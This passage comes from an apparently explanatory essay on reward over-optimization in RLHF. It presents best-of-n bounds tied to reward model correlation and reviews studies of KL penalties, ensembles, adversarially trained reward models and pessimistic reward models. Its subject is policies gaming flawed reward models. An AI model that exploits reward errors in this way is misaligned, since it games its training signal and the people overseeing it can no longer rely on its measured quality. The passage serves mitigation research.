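|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.99 |

A team whose reward model has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality can safely pick from 16 samples but has no guarantee at 100. Raising the correlation to 0.95 makes 100 safe. The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend is also proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the same improvement roughly halves it. These are worst-case figures, and real errors usually do less harm.

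The correlation here is measured on the starting policy's own responses, so a team that restrains the optimizer needs only ordinary accuracy on familiar text. Robustness on unfamiliar responses matters if the team wants to optimize beyond the guaranteed range. How much robustness a good reward model needs therefore depends on how far the team intends to optimize, which it should decide before the run.

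Experiments that vary both the reward model and the restraint are consistent with this. Ivison and colleagues could use a lower KL penalty with their 70B reward models than with their 13B ones, and Coste and colleagues needed a far smaller penalty with cautious ensembles than with a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles gave more reward for the same KL divergence, and they call the KL penalty complementary to more robust reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) proposes another way to restrain the policy, but also trains its reward model with a technique for better generalization, on the grounds that the two can be combined.

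Repairing the reward model can also partly restrain the optimizer. If strange responses no longer score well, training pushes the policy toward them less. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, at two KL penalties. The policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models tended to move less per token from the original models. With a penalty of 0.01, a language model judge preferred one of these policies to the original Llama model on 57.7% of prompts and preferred the original on 37.3%.

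*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) goes furthest in this direction. It proposes a reward model that deliberately underestimates reward, and claims that a policy can maximize it greedily with no penalty, which would make restraint unnecessary. The paper names instability as the main difficulty, because the policy learns from a reward model that keeps changing. The shared errors in the Google ensembles are also a reason for doubt, since caution based on disagreement between reward models can't protect against a mistake they all make.

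The experiment by Coste and colleagues comes closest to testing the falsifiable version of the claim. At every KL penalty they tried, the cautious ensembles matched or beat the average single reward model, so on that task better restraint alone did not outperform the repair. But they compared scores at the end of 3,000 PPO steps, by which time a weakly restrained policy may be well past its best. Stopping each run at its peak might have produced a smaller gap. Bukharin and colleagues recorded the best score in each run, and by that measure the repair added little.
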